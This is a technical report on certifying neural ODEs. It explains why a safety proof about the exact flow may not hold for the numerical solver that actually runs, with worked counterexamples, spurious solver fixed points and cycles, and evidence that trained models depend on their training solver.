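# Certifying a neural ODE: the exact flow or the solver that runs

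## What does it mean to certify a neural ODE?

A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, is a machine-learning model that produces its output by solving a differential equation. An ordinary differential equation gives the rate at which a state changes, so a starting state determines the later ones. In a neural ODE, this rate comes from a neural network rather than a physical law such as Newton's, and training adjusts the network's weights until the final states fit the data. Researchers fitted models of this kind to chemical reactions in the early 1990s, and the idea spread widely after *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) proposed it as a replacement for a deep stack of network layers.

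Certifying a neural ODE means proving that its outputs stay within safe limits for a whole range of inputs. The proof must be about a specific function, but a neural ODE involves two. The differential equation defines the first, which nobody can evaluate exactly, so a computer approximates it with a numerical solver, which computes a slightly different function. A proof about one does not automatically apply to the other.

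### The equation and its flow

In symbols, the model is

dx/dt = f(x), where x(0) is the input and x(T) is the output.

Here f is a neural network and T is a fixed end time, often 1. The function f is the vector field, which gives the direction and speed of change at every state x. The flow φ maps x(0) to x(T) along the true solution. Most practical models add an ordinary layer before the equation to turn the raw input into x(0), and another after it to turn x(T) into class scores or a prediction. Many also let f depend on the time t, but these models can be written in the same form by adding time to the state as a coordinate whose rate of change is always 1.

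The flow is only well defined if each input has exactly one solution. This fails for dx/dt = √|x| with x(0) = 0, which is solved by both x(t) = 0 and x(t) = t²/4, so the input 0 has no single output. Uniqueness fails here because √|x| is infinitely steep at zero. A Lipschitz vector field f cannot be infinitely steep, because there is a number L, its Lipschitz constant, such that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for all states x and y. If two solutions start a distance d apart, the gap between them then grows at a rate of at most L times its current size, so at time T it is at most d·e^(LT). Two solutions with the same start have d = 0 and must therefore coincide. A classical theorem of Picard guarantees that a solution exists.

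Networks built from weight matrices and common activation functions, such as tanh or ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), are Lipschitz, so their φ is well defined. Applying the same argument backwards in time shows that two different starting states never reach the same final state. The argument also gives a rough idea of how sensitive a flow can be. With L = 5 and T = 1, e^(LT) is about 148, so two nearly identical inputs may end up about 148 times further apart.

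### What a solver computes

Picard's theorem guarantees a solution but gives no formula for it, and when f is a neural network there is practically never a formula to find. In *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?*, Ott, Hennig and colleagues (2020) call the flow intractable to evaluate and give the numerical scheme its own symbol. This report also uses a separate symbol, Ψ, for the solver map, the function from x(0) to the output that a particular solver computes.

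The simplest solver is Euler's method. It divides the interval from 0 to T into K steps of size h = T/K, and at each step it follows the arrow at the current state in a straight line:

next x = x + h f(x).

The true solution bends during the step while Euler's line does not. Runge–Kutta methods reduce the damage by evaluating f at several trial points within the step and combining the results. The midpoint method, one of the simplest, uses two evaluations:

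k₁ = f(x), k₂ = f(x + (h/2) k₁), next x = x + h k₂.

The midpoint method takes half an Euler step, evaluates the vector field f there, and uses that value for the whole step. The classical fourth-order method evaluates f four times, once at the start of the step, twice near the middle and once at the end, and moves along the weighted average (k₁ + 2k₂ + 2k₃ + k₄)/6 of the results. Shapovalova and Tsay (2025), in *Training Neural ODEs Using Fully Discretized Simultaneous Optimization*, write all such methods in one form, where the new state is the old state plus the step size h times a function built from f that depends on the method.

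The local error is the error from one step that starts at the exact solution. The global error is the error at time T, after local errors have accumulated and the equation has stretched or shrunk them. A method has order p if, for a smooth enough f, its local error shrinks in proportion to h^(p+1) as h goes to zero. The global error then shrinks in proportion to h^p, one power fewer, because smaller steps mean more steps. Euler's method has order 1 and the midpoint method has order 2.

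For example, the exact solution of dx/dt = −x with x(0) = 1 is about 0.3679 at T = 1. Euler's method gives 0.25 with two steps and 0.3164 with four, so halving the step cuts the error by slightly more than half, from 0.118 to 0.051. With the same step counts, the midpoint method gives 0.3906 and 0.3725, and its error falls from 0.0227 to 0.0046, a factor of about 4.9. Because the midpoint method is second-order, this factor should approach four as the steps get smaller.

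For Euler's method applied to a neural ODE, *Universal Approximation Constraints of Narrow ResNets* (2026) has an explicit bound. Leaving aside the layer after the equation, the global error is at most

(M h / 2L) · (e^(LT) − 1),

where M bounds the second derivative of the solution, that is, how sharply it bends. The bound is linear in h, as order 1 requires, but the exponential factor can make it very large unless h is tiny. It also assumes that f has a continuous derivative, which holds for tanh networks and fails for ReLU ones.

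### Residual networks as Euler steps

Neural ODEs grew out of a resemblance between Euler's method and residual networks (ResNets). Each block of a ResNet adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it, so a block with learned function f outputs x + f(x), which is an Euler step with h = 1. Chen and colleagues arrived at the differential equation by taking the limit of more layers and smaller steps. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they replaced six residual blocks with a single ODE solve. The resulting network had a test error of 0.42%, compared with 0.41% for the ResNet, and used about a third as many parameters (0.22 million compared with 0.60 million).

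*Universal Approximation Constraints of Narrow ResNets* includes a proof that Euler's method with K steps turns a neural ODE into a residual network with K layers. Conversely, a residual network whose layers share the same form, though not necessarily the same weights, is the Euler discretization of some neural ODE. This correspondence does not guarantee that the network's output is close to the ODE's exact flow, because a step of size 1 may be far too coarse. In *Deep learning from a control vantage point*, Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) show that the output converges to the flow if each layer's correction shrinks like one over the number of layers, the weights stay bounded, the activation function is smooth, and the starting states lie in a bounded region.

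The useful fact for certification is that a run of Euler's method with a preset number of steps is algebraically an ordinary feedforward network, even if it approximates the flow badly.

### Certificates and reachable sets

A certificate for a function F is a proof that the output F(x) lies in a safe set S for every input x in a set X. In image classification, X might contain every image whose pixels each differ from a given photograph by at most 1%, and S might contain every output that gives the correct label the highest score. In a control problem, X might be a range of starting positions and S the region clear of obstacles. Testing can't prove that F is safe on all of X, because X has infinitely many members and each test run covers only one.

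Most verifiers, the programs that look for such proofs, work with the reachable set F(X), which contains all the outputs that inputs in X can produce. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, distinguishes this forward calculation from a backward one, which starts at a target set of states and finds the earlier states that lead to it. The exact forward set is usually too complicated to compute, so the verifier computes an over-approximation, a simpler set such as a box that is guaranteed to contain it. If the whole box lies inside S, the certificate holds. If part of the box lies outside S, the result is inconclusive, because the model may be unsafe or the box may be too big.

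A verifier is sound if everything it declares safe is safe. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) defines soundness in terms of sets, requiring the computed set to include the output of every input in X. Completeness is the converse, that every point in the computed set is the output of some input in X. An over-approximation is sound but not complete.

A verifier can bound a process that runs in steps one step at a time. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a widely used tool for bounding neural networks, describes how to enclose all the states that one step can produce and use that enclosure as the input set for the next step. The resulting finite list of sets is called a reachable tube. For a differential equation, the tube must also cover every instant between the steps, which requires different mathematics.

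Soundness is relative to the function that the verifier models. A verifier can be sound for F while its guarantees don't apply to a different function that the machine runs. Bugs can also make a tool unsound even when its underlying method is correct. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026) reports soundness bugs in two implementations of reachability algorithms for differential equations, found by checking the computations with a proof checker.

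### One question about two functions

With φ for the flow and Ψ for the solver map, there are two ways to ask whether a neural ODE is safe:

Flow query: is φ(x) in S for every x in X?

Solver query: is Ψ(x) in S for every x in X?

The flow query and the solver query use the same vector field, end time and two sets. For Euler's method, Ψ(x) is the result of applying the rule "add h f(x)" K times, so the solver query concerns a finite chain of additions, multiplications and activation functions. The flow query concerns a curve for which we have no formula, so a verifier has to enclose it using only what the differential equation implies.

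Recent work addresses both questions. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* covers rigorous enclosures of the exact solutions of polynomial differential equations, starting from infinitely many initial states. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) includes a reachability problem for neural ODEs, which is to determine whether the discretized trajectory enters a given region within a set number of steps. This is a question about the solver, and answering it does not by itself establish what the exact trajectory does.

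The solver map Ψ, as defined so far, uses exact real numbers, but the program that runs uses floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, and rounds after nearly every operation. A complete description therefore includes the floating-point program as a third object, alongside the flow and the solver map in exact arithmetic. Users can also change the precision. According to the FAQ for Diffrax, a library of differential-equation solvers for the JAX programming framework, JAX defaults to 32-bit numbers, and the advice for a solve that takes too many steps or otherwise goes wrong is to try 64-bit.

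### Which solvers people use

For a given T, a trained vector field has one flow but a separate solver map for each choice of solver and settings. When they introduced neural ODEs, Chen and colleagues noted that changing the solver's accuracy setting changes the network's behaviour, and suggested that one could train at high accuracy and switch to lower accuracy at test time. A certificate for Ψ is therefore incomplete until it specifies the solver and its settings.

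The main division is between fixed-step and adaptive solvers. A fixed-step solver takes the same steps, set in advance, for every input. An adaptive solver estimates the error of each step and adjusts the step size to match, so its steps depend on the input. In a demonstration of torchode, a solver library for PyTorch, on 16 random inputs to one small network, the solver attempted between five and eight steps per input.

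The user controls an adaptive solver through its tolerance, a limit on the estimated error of one step. Users usually set two numbers, an absolute tolerance and a relative tolerance, and the library calculates the limit as the absolute tolerance plus the relative tolerance times the size of the state.

Published models use a variety of solvers. Chen and colleagues used an implicit Adams method, which reuses information from earlier steps and solves an equation at each new one. Laber, Eliassi-Rad and Klein (2026), in *When do neural ordinary differential equations generalize on complex networks?*, used the Dormand–Prince method, a fifth-order Runge–Kutta method that adjusts its step size using a fourth-order companion, and set both tolerances to 10⁻⁴. For a model that estimates motion between video frames, Mirvakhabova, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Optical Flow Field via Neural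 Ordinary Differential Equation*, chose the midpoint method because it was faster than the adaptive Runge–Kutta method they tried in some experiments, with no significant difference in accuracy. They also report a tolerance of 10⁻³, which a fixed-step run does not use.

Library documentation also varies in the solvers and tolerances it uses. Diffrax's *Step size controllers* recommends one pair of tolerances for easy problems and a much stricter pair for accurate work, while the example in Diffrax's *Getting started* uses another pair. The example in torchode's *Step size controllers* uses a method by Tsitouras, which SciML, a collection of solvers for the Julia language, recommends for most problems that do not mix very fast and very slow changes. torchdyn, another PyTorch library, and torchdiffeq, the library that Chen and colleagues released, each have their own defaults.

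| Where the setting appears | Solver | Relative tolerance | Absolute tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffrax, easy problems | any adaptive | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Diffrax, accurate work | any adaptive | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Diffrax, first example | Dormand–Prince | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| torchode, example | Tsitouras | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| torchdiffeq defaults, as reproduced by torchode | Dormand–Prince | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ |
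| torchdyn, default | any adaptive | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |

The relative tolerances in the table differ by a factor of 10,000. Even equal tolerances may not give equal accuracy, since their exact meaning depends on the solver, according to the Diffrax documentation. A small tolerance also doesn't guarantee an equally small error at time T, because it limits only the estimated local error. The documentation gives the example of a simple pendulum that swings for 1,000 units of time. Its sample code labels as "incorrect" the controller with tolerances of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁶, the pair suggested for easy problems.

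## Can the exact flow and the solver give opposite safety verdicts?

They can, in both directions, and equations with a single state variable are enough to show it.

### A safe flow with an unsafe solver

One example is dx/dt = −4 tanh(x), whose right-hand side is a neural network with one hidden unit. The inputs are the numbers from 0.5 to 1.5, T is 10, and an output is safe if it lies between −1 and 1.

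This equation has an exact solution. The rate of change of sinh x is cosh x times dx/dt, which works out to −4 sinh x, so

sinh x(t) = sinh x(0) · e^(−4t).

For the largest input, sinh(1.5) is about 2.13, and e^(−40) is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Every output of the flow is therefore positive and smaller than 10⁻¹⁷, so the flow is safe.

Euler's method with h = 1 applies the rule "next x = x − 4 tanh(x)" ten times. From 0.5 it goes to −1.35, 2.15, −1.75 and 2.02, and after ten steps it is at 1.92. Each step overshoots zero, and the iterates settle into a cycle between c and −c. Putting these into the rule gives −c = c − 4 tanh(c), or c = 2 tanh(c), which has the positive solution c ≈ 1.915.

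The first step takes all the other inputs to points between −2.15 and −1.34. From any point at a distance of 1.34 to 2.15 from zero, the next step lands on the opposite side of zero, at a distance in the same range. All the solver's outputs are therefore unsafe, although a proof that the flow is safe would be correct.

For a general step size h, a cycle requires c = 2h tanh(c), or tanh(c)/c = 1/(2h). The ratio tanh(c)/c is close to 1 for small c and falls towards 0 as c grows, so a positive solution exists exactly when 1/(2h) is less than 1, which means h is greater than 1/2. If h is 1/2 or less, every step brings a nonzero state closer to zero, so no cycle of any length is possible. With h = 1/4, the input 1.5 goes to 0.595, then 0.061, then less than 0.0001.

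As the number of steps increases, the solver's verdict changes from unsafe to safe before the cycle disappears. With 15 steps the cycle is at ±1.03 and the solver is unsafe. With 16 steps the cycle is at ±0.89 and every output is safe, so the solver and the exact flow get the same verdict even though the solver's answer is wrong by about 0.89.

The example does not depend on its long time span. The equation dx/dt = −40 tanh(x), solved up to T = 1 in ten steps of 0.1, gives exactly the same numbers.

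### An unsafe flow with a safe solver

Now suppose dx/dt = x, inputs range from 0 to 1, T = 1, and outputs are safe if they are at most 2.5. The flow multiplies its input by e, so its largest output is about 2.718 and it is unsafe. A single Euler step maps x to 2x, so the solver's largest output is 2 and it is safe. The vector field ReLU(x) gives the same results, since it equals x for all the states involved.

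The true solution curves upwards and Euler's straight lines run below it, so Euler's method underestimates the output for any number of steps. K steps multiply the input by (1 + 1/K)^K, which is 2.488 for five steps and 2.522 for six. Five steps still pass the test that the exact flow fails. One step of the midpoint method multiplies the input by exactly 2.5, so it passes too. One step of the classical fourth-order method multiplies it by 2.708 and fails, as the exact flow does.

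Ordinary discretization error can reverse a safety verdict for almost any model. If the largest outputs of the flow and the solver differ at all, one will satisfy a safety limit set between them and the other will violate it. Smaller steps narrow the gap, but a guarantee needs a proven bound on the error, which a later section covers.

### Trajectories that cannot cross

In the tanh example, Euler's method jumps back and forth across zero, which is more than a loss of accuracy because no flow could do it. Zero is a solution of the equation, and because solutions are unique, two of them can't meet. Dupont, Doucet and Teh derive several limits on neural ODEs from this fact in *Augmented Neural ODEs* (2019).

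With a single state variable, this means that a flow preserves order, so if x < y, then φ(x) < φ(y). If one solution started below another and ended above it, the difference between them would change sign. Since the difference is continuous, it would be zero at some moment, and the solutions would meet.

Euler's method can break this rule in one step. For dx/dt = −2x with h = 1, the step maps x to x − 2x = −x, flipping the sign of every input. The flow multiplies inputs by e^(−2), about 0.135, and keeps their signs. *Embedding Capabilities of Neural ODEs* (2023) uses the map from x to −x as its example of a function that no scalar neural ODE can represent, since it keeps 0 in place while moving every other point across it. If the inputs run from 0.5 to 1 and negative outputs are unsafe, the flow is safe and all the solver's outputs are unsafe.

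A coarse step can also map two inputs to the same output. One Euler step of dx/dt = 2 ReLU(−x) with h = 1 computes x + 2 ReLU(−x), which is the absolute value of x, so −0.5 and 0.5 both go to 0.5. Under the exact flow, negative states move towards zero but never reach it, and zero and positive states stay put.

*On Neural Differential Equations* (2022) considers the points −1, 0 and 1/2, with the outer two in one class and the middle one in the other. A scalar flow followed by a single threshold can't separate the classes, because the flow keeps 0 between the other two points. The absolute-value step sends the points to 1, 0 and 1/2, so a threshold at 1/4 separates them. A solver can therefore classify points correctly using a vector field whose exact flow can't.

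### What flows cannot represent in higher dimensions

In two or more dimensions, trajectories can go around each other. The equations dx/dt = −πa and da/dt = πx rotate the plane by half a turn between t = 0 and t = 1, taking the point (x, 0) to (−x, 0). A flow with a second coordinate can therefore flip the sign of x.

Dupont and colleagues prove that a flow in any dimension is a homeomorphism, meaning it is continuous, matches inputs to outputs one to one, and has a continuous inverse. It can therefore stretch and bend a region but can't tear or fold it.

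Their main example is a ball surrounded by a shell, or in two dimensions a disc inside a ring. The model, a flow followed by a linear layer, should output −1 on the disc and 1 on the ring. This is impossible because no linear layer can separate the two after the flow. The ring's inner edge encloses a larger disc, and the flow takes the edge of this larger disc to the edge of its image and the interior to the interior. Any point inside the image lies on a straight segment between two points of its edge, so a linear function takes a value there between its values at those two points. If the linear layer gives every edge point a value above some threshold, it therefore does the same for every interior point, including those from the original disc.

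Dupont and colleagues also trained models on these tasks and ran each experiment 20 times. In one dimension, a residual network fitted the data easily, but a neural ODE could not approximate it. A scalar flow trained to swap −1 and 1 learned to send every input to zero, which minimizes the average squared error when swapping is impossible. In two dimensions, the neural ODE eventually approximated the target because the training data consisted of separate points, and the flow could squeeze the disc out through the gaps between them. The solver then needed many more evaluations of f, and the model generalized poorly to points in the gaps.

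To fix this, they append extra coordinates, set to zero at the start, so that the flow can lift the disc out of the ring. The flow on the enlarged space is still invertible, but the map from the original input to the final prediction is no longer bound by the old restrictions. Order-preservation arguments about a model must therefore refer to the full state, including the added coordinates.

### When is an Euler step invertible?

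An Euler step can't merge two states if hL is less than 1, where L is the Lipschitz constant of f. Suppose that x and y have the same next state:

x + h f(x) = y + h f(y).

Rearranging gives |x − y| = h|f(x) − f(y)|, and the Lipschitz condition makes the right-hand side at most hL|x − y|. If hL is less than 1, this is only possible when x = y, so neither a single step nor a sequence of steps can merge two different states. With one state variable, the steps also preserve order, because each step changes the gap between two states by less than the gap itself.

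The absolute-value example, where L = 2, shows that the limit is sharp. A step of size h multiplies negative states by 1 − 2h. These states keep their order for h below 1/2, become zero at h = 1/2, and fold onto the positive side for larger h.

Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2018), in *Invertible Residual Networks*, use the same condition to build residual networks with an inverse. If a block adds g(x) to its input and g has a Lipschitz constant below 1, every output y comes from exactly one input. Starting from x = y, one can find that input by repeatedly replacing x with y − g(x). Each replacement multiplies the error by at most the Lipschitz constant. For an Euler step, where g is h times f, the inverse magnifies differences by at most a factor of 1/(1 − hL).

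To enforce the condition, Behrmann and colleagues rescale the weight matrices during training, using an estimate of how much each matrix can stretch a vector. Because this estimate is always too low, rescaling alone does not prove that the constant is below 1, so they check the exact values after training. The constrained networks matched ordinary ones at classifying standard image datasets. In a one-dimensional demonstration, an ordinary residual network produced paths that crossed and merged, while the constrained network's paths stayed apart. Ott and colleagues also found crossings in neural ODEs trained with large steps.

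The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For dx/dt = 5x with h = 1, hL is 5, but the step multiplies the state by 6, which is invertible. The condition also doesn't guarantee that the solver is accurate. In the growth example, five Euler steps have hL = 0.2, so they preserve order and have an inverse, but they still give the wrong verdict.

Continuous normalizing flows are neural ODEs that transform a simple probability distribution into a complicated one, and they need an inverse to compute probabilities. The exact flow always has one, but Onken and Ruthotto (2020) show in *Discretize-Optimize vs. Optimize-Discretize for Time-Series Regression and Continuous Normalizing Flows* that too coarse a discretization can compromise invertibility.

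*Universal Approximation Constraints of Narrow ResNets* relates these restrictions to the size of a residual network's corrections. A smooth neural ODE with a linear output layer and no extra coordinates can't have a critical point, an input where the gradient of the output is zero, such as the bottom of a valley. Residual networks of any depth provably share this limitation if each layer's correction is small enough relative to the part of the state that passes through unchanged. Larger corrections can remove the limitation, but it returns when they dominate the layer completely.

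*Universal Approximation Constraints of Narrow ResNets* reports experiments on a disc-in-ring task using residual networks with two units per layer. With standard starting weights, the trained networks typically enclosed the disc correctly. With starting weights scaled close to zero, they misclassified points in a "tunnel" through the ring.

### False fixed points and false cycles

A fixed point of a differential equation is a state where f(x) = 0, so a solution that starts there stays there. A fixed point of a solver is a state that one step leaves unchanged. Runge–Kutta methods keep all the true fixed points, but many add false ones, where the solver stays put even though f(x) is not zero.

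Euler's method can't do this, because x + h f(x) = x forces f(x) to be zero. Its errors take other forms, such as the false cycle in the tanh example. Improved Euler, a second-order Runge–Kutta method, averages the values of f at the beginning and end of an Euler step:

next x = x + (h/2) (f(x) + f(x + h f(x))).

For dx/dt = −4 tanh(x) with h = 1, an Euler step from 1.915 leads to −1.915. The slopes at these two points are −3.83 and 3.83. Improved Euler averages them to zero, so it stays at 1.915. This false fixed point attracts nearby states. Starting from 0.5, the numerical solution climbs steadily to 1.89 after ten steps, which looks like normal convergence, while the true solution falls to zero.

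The midpoint method has a false fixed point at 1.915 too, but for a different reason. Its trial half-step lands exactly on zero, where f is also zero, so the full step leaves the state unchanged. This one repels nearby states, so a run is unlikely to settle on it.

Sweby, Yee and Griffiths (1990), in *On Spurious Steady-State Solutions of Explicit Runge-Kutta Schemes*, compared Euler's method with four higher-order methods on the logistic equation, du/dt = a u(1 − u), which describes a population u that settles at 1 from any positive start. Their formula for improved Euler gives false fixed points at 0.6 and 1.2 when ah = 2.5, where h is the step size. *On unconventional discretisations* (2026) reports that, in its Runge–Kutta simulations of the same equation, runs starting above the true fixed point move to the upper of two false ones, and runs starting below it move to the lower one.

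A common safeguard is to keep h below the stability limit, the largest step size at which the solver still returns to the true fixed point after a small disturbance. Sweby and colleagues found that this safeguard does not rule out false fixed points. For the midpoint method, the limit is ah = 2, but a false fixed point exists at 1 + 2/(ah) for every step size. It attracts nearby states when ah is below about 1.236. With ah = 1, a computed population that starts at 3 stays there. The classical fourth-order method also has false fixed points below its limit of about 2.785, and some lie between 0 and 1, where a user might well start a simulation.

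The two values in Euler's cycles are exactly the false fixed points of improved Euler. A cycle between u and v requires the two Euler steps to cancel, so f(u) + f(v) = 0, which is also the condition for improved Euler to stay put. With Euler, the user can at least see from the oscillation that something is wrong.

*A Unified Approach to Spurious Solutions Introduced by Time Discretisation. Part I* (Iserles, Peplow and Stuart) shows for several families of methods that false solutions often branch off from true fixed points as the step size changes. In the tanh example, the cycle emerges from zero as h passes 1/2.

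### Which methods have them

Among explicit Runge–Kutta methods, which compute each step without solving an equation, only Euler's method is free of false fixed points. *Equilibria of Runge-Kutta methods* (Hairer, Iserles and Sanz-Serna, 1990) proves this for fixed step sizes. A step uses f at only a few points, so unless the method reduces to Euler's, one can choose values of f at those points whose weighted average is zero even though f is not zero at the current state. A polynomial whose degree is at most the number of evaluations is enough, so false fixed points can occur even with simple vector fields.

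Implicit methods, which solve an equation at each step, differ in whether they can have false fixed points. According to Hairer and colleagues, the two-stage Gauss method, of order 4, has none, while the three-stage Gauss method, of order 6, can have them.

Humphries (1993), in *Spurious solutions of numerical methods for initial value problems*, also covers linear multistep methods, which combine values from several earlier steps. The standard stable ones never have false fixed points, but many have false cycles. The implicit Adams methods belong to this family if the program solves the equation at each step. A common shortcut is to predict the next state and then correct it a fixed number of times. Humphries shows that this can create false fixed points, no matter how many corrections it uses.

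| Method, with fixed steps | False fixed points | False cycles of two values |
|---|---|---|
| Euler | never | possible |
| Midpoint, improved Euler, classical fourth-order | possible | possible |
| Two-stage Gauss | never | possible |
| Stable linear multistep methods | never | depends on the method |
| Trapezoidal rule | never | never |

The trapezoidal rule, an implicit method of order 2, cannot cycle between two distinct points u and v. It steps from u to v by adding (h/2)(f(u) + f(v)), and a step from v back to u would add the same quantity. Then v − u would equal u − v, so u = v.

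For a Lipschitz vector field, small enough steps remove these false solutions. Suppose Euler's method cycles between u and v. Then v − u = h f(u) and u − v = h f(v), so f(v) = −f(u) and the two values of f differ by 2|f(u)|. The Lipschitz condition limits this difference to L|u − v|, which is hL|f(u)|. A cycle is therefore possible only if hL is at least 2. In the tanh example L is 4, which gives the same threshold of h = 1/2 as the direct calculation.

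Humphries proves that every Runge–Kutta method has a similar step-size threshold, equal to a method-dependent constant divided by L. Below this threshold, the method has no false fixed points and no cycles that alternate between two values. The theorem requires one Lipschitz constant that holds for all states. Humphries remarks that few interesting differential equations meet this requirement, but ordinary tanh and ReLU networks do.

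Without such a constant, false solutions can exist at every step size h. For dy/dt = −y³, Euler's method has a cycle between √(2/h) and −√(2/h), which moves outwards as h shrinks. With h = 0.1, the cycle is at about ±4.47. The true solution from 5 falls towards zero, while Euler's method goes from 5 to −7.5, then to 34.7, and keeps growing in magnitude without bound.

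## Do trained neural ODEs depend on the solver they were trained with?

Many do, if the solver took coarse steps during training. Training adjusts the vector field f until the solver's outputs fit the data, without computing the exact flow. When the solver makes large errors, the best-fitting f compensates for them. Switching to a more accurate solver then removes the errors but not the compensation, so the results get worse.

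### Changing the solver after training

*ResNet After All* (Ott et al., ICLR 2021) tested for solver dependence by training a model with one solver and running it with another. If the predictions really come from a differential equation, any solver at least as accurate as the original should reproduce them.

They used four classification tasks. Two were MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The third was to separate points on the middle of three concentric spheres from points on the inner and outer ones. The fourth was to predict, from a particle's initial position and velocity, which of three valleys it would come to rest in as it rolled with friction. A differential equation generates the labels for this last task, so a neural ODE should suit it well.

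Each model was the equation followed by one linear layer. Ott and colleagues trained with Euler's method or the classical fourth-order method, using 1 to 256 steps on the synthetic tasks and up to 64 on the images. They then ran the Euler-trained models with Euler, midpoint and fourth-order solvers, at step sizes between half and twice the original. They tested the models trained with the fourth-order method using only that method. The results are averages over five runs, excluding those where training failed.

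When models were tested with the solver used in training, their accuracy did not clearly depend on the step size. Models trained with small steps also kept their accuracy under every more accurate solver, but those trained with large steps lost accuracy sharply when the solver was changed. One therefore can't tell from a good test score with the original solver whether a model depends on that solver.

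Ott and colleagues also looked at the paths the solver traces between its steps. Two paths cross if partial steps from two different states land on the same point, although the full steps end at different states. Exact solutions never cross. In the valley task, a model trained with h = 1/8 produced crossing paths, and one trained with h = 1/256 produced smooth paths that stayed apart.

Crossing paths are a useful warning sign of solver error but a poor general test. Even accurate Euler paths can cross at tiny angles when two inputs lie close to the same solution curve, because their straight segments start at different places along it. In three or more dimensions, two paths can also miss each other even when the solver is very inaccurate. Comparing the model's accuracy under different solvers works in any dimension.

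### The critical step size

For each task, Ott and colleagues found a critical step size. If a model was trained with smaller steps than this, its predictions did not depend on the solver, as long as the new solver was at least as accurate as the one used in training. The fourth-order method allowed larger steps than Euler's method, as its smaller error would suggest.

The table gives the two settings on either side of the transition for Euler training, measured in evaluations of f. Euler's method needs one evaluation per step, so these numbers are close to the step counts. The last two columns refer to an algorithm that searches for the critical step size during training.

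| Task | Evaluations near the transition | Best accuracy, solver-independent runs | Average evaluations, adaptation algorithm | Accuracy, adaptation algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentric spheres, two dimensions | 65–129 | 99.2% | 100.5 | 98.9% |
| Three valleys | 33–65 | 79.0% | 43.3 | 76.5% |
| MNIST | 9–16 | 96.5% | 9.8 | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 17–33 | 54.7% | 21.9 | 55.0% |

The synthetic tasks needed the most steps, even though their inputs are only two-dimensional. (One sentence in the first version of the paper gives their critical step sizes as larger than those of the image tasks, but the table implies they were smaller.) The sphere task is hard for a flow in the plane for the same reason as the disc inside a ring. A coarse Euler step can fold the rings, so training with coarse steps allows solutions that no flow can produce.

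The adaptation algorithm starts with a step size from a standard rule for choosing a solver's first step. After every 50 training iterations, it measures accuracy on one batch, once with the training solver and once with a more accurate solver. If the more accurate solver does significantly worse, the algorithm reduces the step size and training continues, which gives f time to recover. Otherwise it cautiously increases the step size. The experiments used Euler's method for training and the midpoint method for the check. The number of steps kept fluctuating because the algorithm lengthens the steps until f starts adapting to them, then has to shorten them again.

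Adaptive solvers showed the same transition, with the tolerance in place of the step size. On the sphere task, Ott and colleagues trained models with a low-order Fehlberg method and with Dormand–Prince. Models trained with loose tolerances depended on the solver's settings, but for those trained with tight tolerances, tightening the tolerance further at test time changed nothing.

A model can pass the swap test without having found the equation behind the data. In the valley task, the true vector field has a sink for each class, a resting point that attracts nearby states. The trained fields had no such sinks and instead pushed the classes towards different regions. Many vector fields give the right labels at time T, so accuracy alone isn't enough to identify the true one.

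### What Euler's method learns from perfect data

A small example shows how the compensation works. Suppose the true system is dx/dt = −x and the training data are exact, so each input x(0) is paired with the output e^(−1) x(0) at T = 1. The model is dx/dt = ax, where a is the only trainable parameter, and the training solver is Euler's method with step size h.

One Euler step multiplies the state by 1 + ah. In the same time, the true system multiplies it by e^(−h). The model fits the data perfectly if the two factors are equal, which gives

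a = (e^(−h) − 1)/h.

This is not −1 for any positive h. With two steps, h is 1/2 and a is −0.787.

| Euler steps in training | Learned a | Output for input 1, training solver | Output for input 1, exact flow of the learned equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.632 | 0.368 | 0.531 |
| 2 | −0.787 | 0.368 | 0.455 |
| 10 | −0.952 | 0.368 | 0.386 |
| 100 | −0.995 | 0.368 | 0.370 |

The correct output is 0.368, and the training solver always produces it. The flow of the learned equation gives a different output, which gets closer to 0.368 as the training steps get smaller. If someone runs the model trained with two steps using four steps instead, to try to make it more accurate, the output changes from 0.368 to 0.416. More steps move the output further from the correct value and towards 0.455, the flow's output for this model.

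Numerical analysts describe this kind of solver error with a modified equation, which is a differential equation whose exact solution passes through the points that the solver computes. For dx/dt = −x with h = 1/2, each Euler step halves the state. The modified equation is dx/dt = −1.386x, because its exact solution also halves every half unit of time. Euler's method makes the decay too fast, and training compensates by learning a decay that is too slow.

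Some solver maps have no modified equation of this type. If the step size h is greater than 1, each Euler step for dx/dt = −x changes the sign of the state, which no flow with one state variable can do.

### The general result

To find out what a model learns, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2022, *On Numerical Integration in Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*) look for an equation that gives the true system's values when solved with the training solver. They call it the inverse modified differential equation. In the example with h = 1/2, it is dx/dt = −0.787x.

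In general, its vector field is a series in the step size,

f_h = f + h f₁ + h² f₂ + …,

where f is the true vector field and the other terms depend on f and the solver. Zhu and colleagues calculate them by expanding both the true solution and the solver's step in powers of h and matching the terms. For Euler's method, f₁ is half the derivative of f times f. With f(x) = −x the derivative is −1, so f₁ = x/2. The next term is −x/6. The learned coefficient is therefore approximately −1 + h/2 − h²/6, which is −0.792 for h = 1/2, close to the exact −0.787.

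For a method of order p, the terms before h^p vanish. The midpoint method has order 2, and in the same example with h = 0.1, training with it gives a coefficient of −1.0018, compared with −0.9516 for Euler's method.

The series usually doesn't converge, so the theorems use only a finite number of its terms. Zhu and colleagues prove that the learned field is close to this shortened version of f_h. The gap is at most a term that shrinks faster than any power of h, plus about 1.58 times the remaining training error. They also bound the distance to the true field, which is at most

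C h^p + 1.58 E.

Here C is a constant independent of h, and E is the largest mismatch between the solver's output and the true output near the given state, divided by T. So even a model with no training error can have a vector field that is wrong by an amount of order h^p.

Their experiments are consistent with this. On data from a pendulum, the error in the learned field shrank in proportion to h^1.01 for Euler's method and h^1.97 for the midpoint method. When they solved the learned equations accurately, the trajectories followed the inverse modified equation more closely than the true one.

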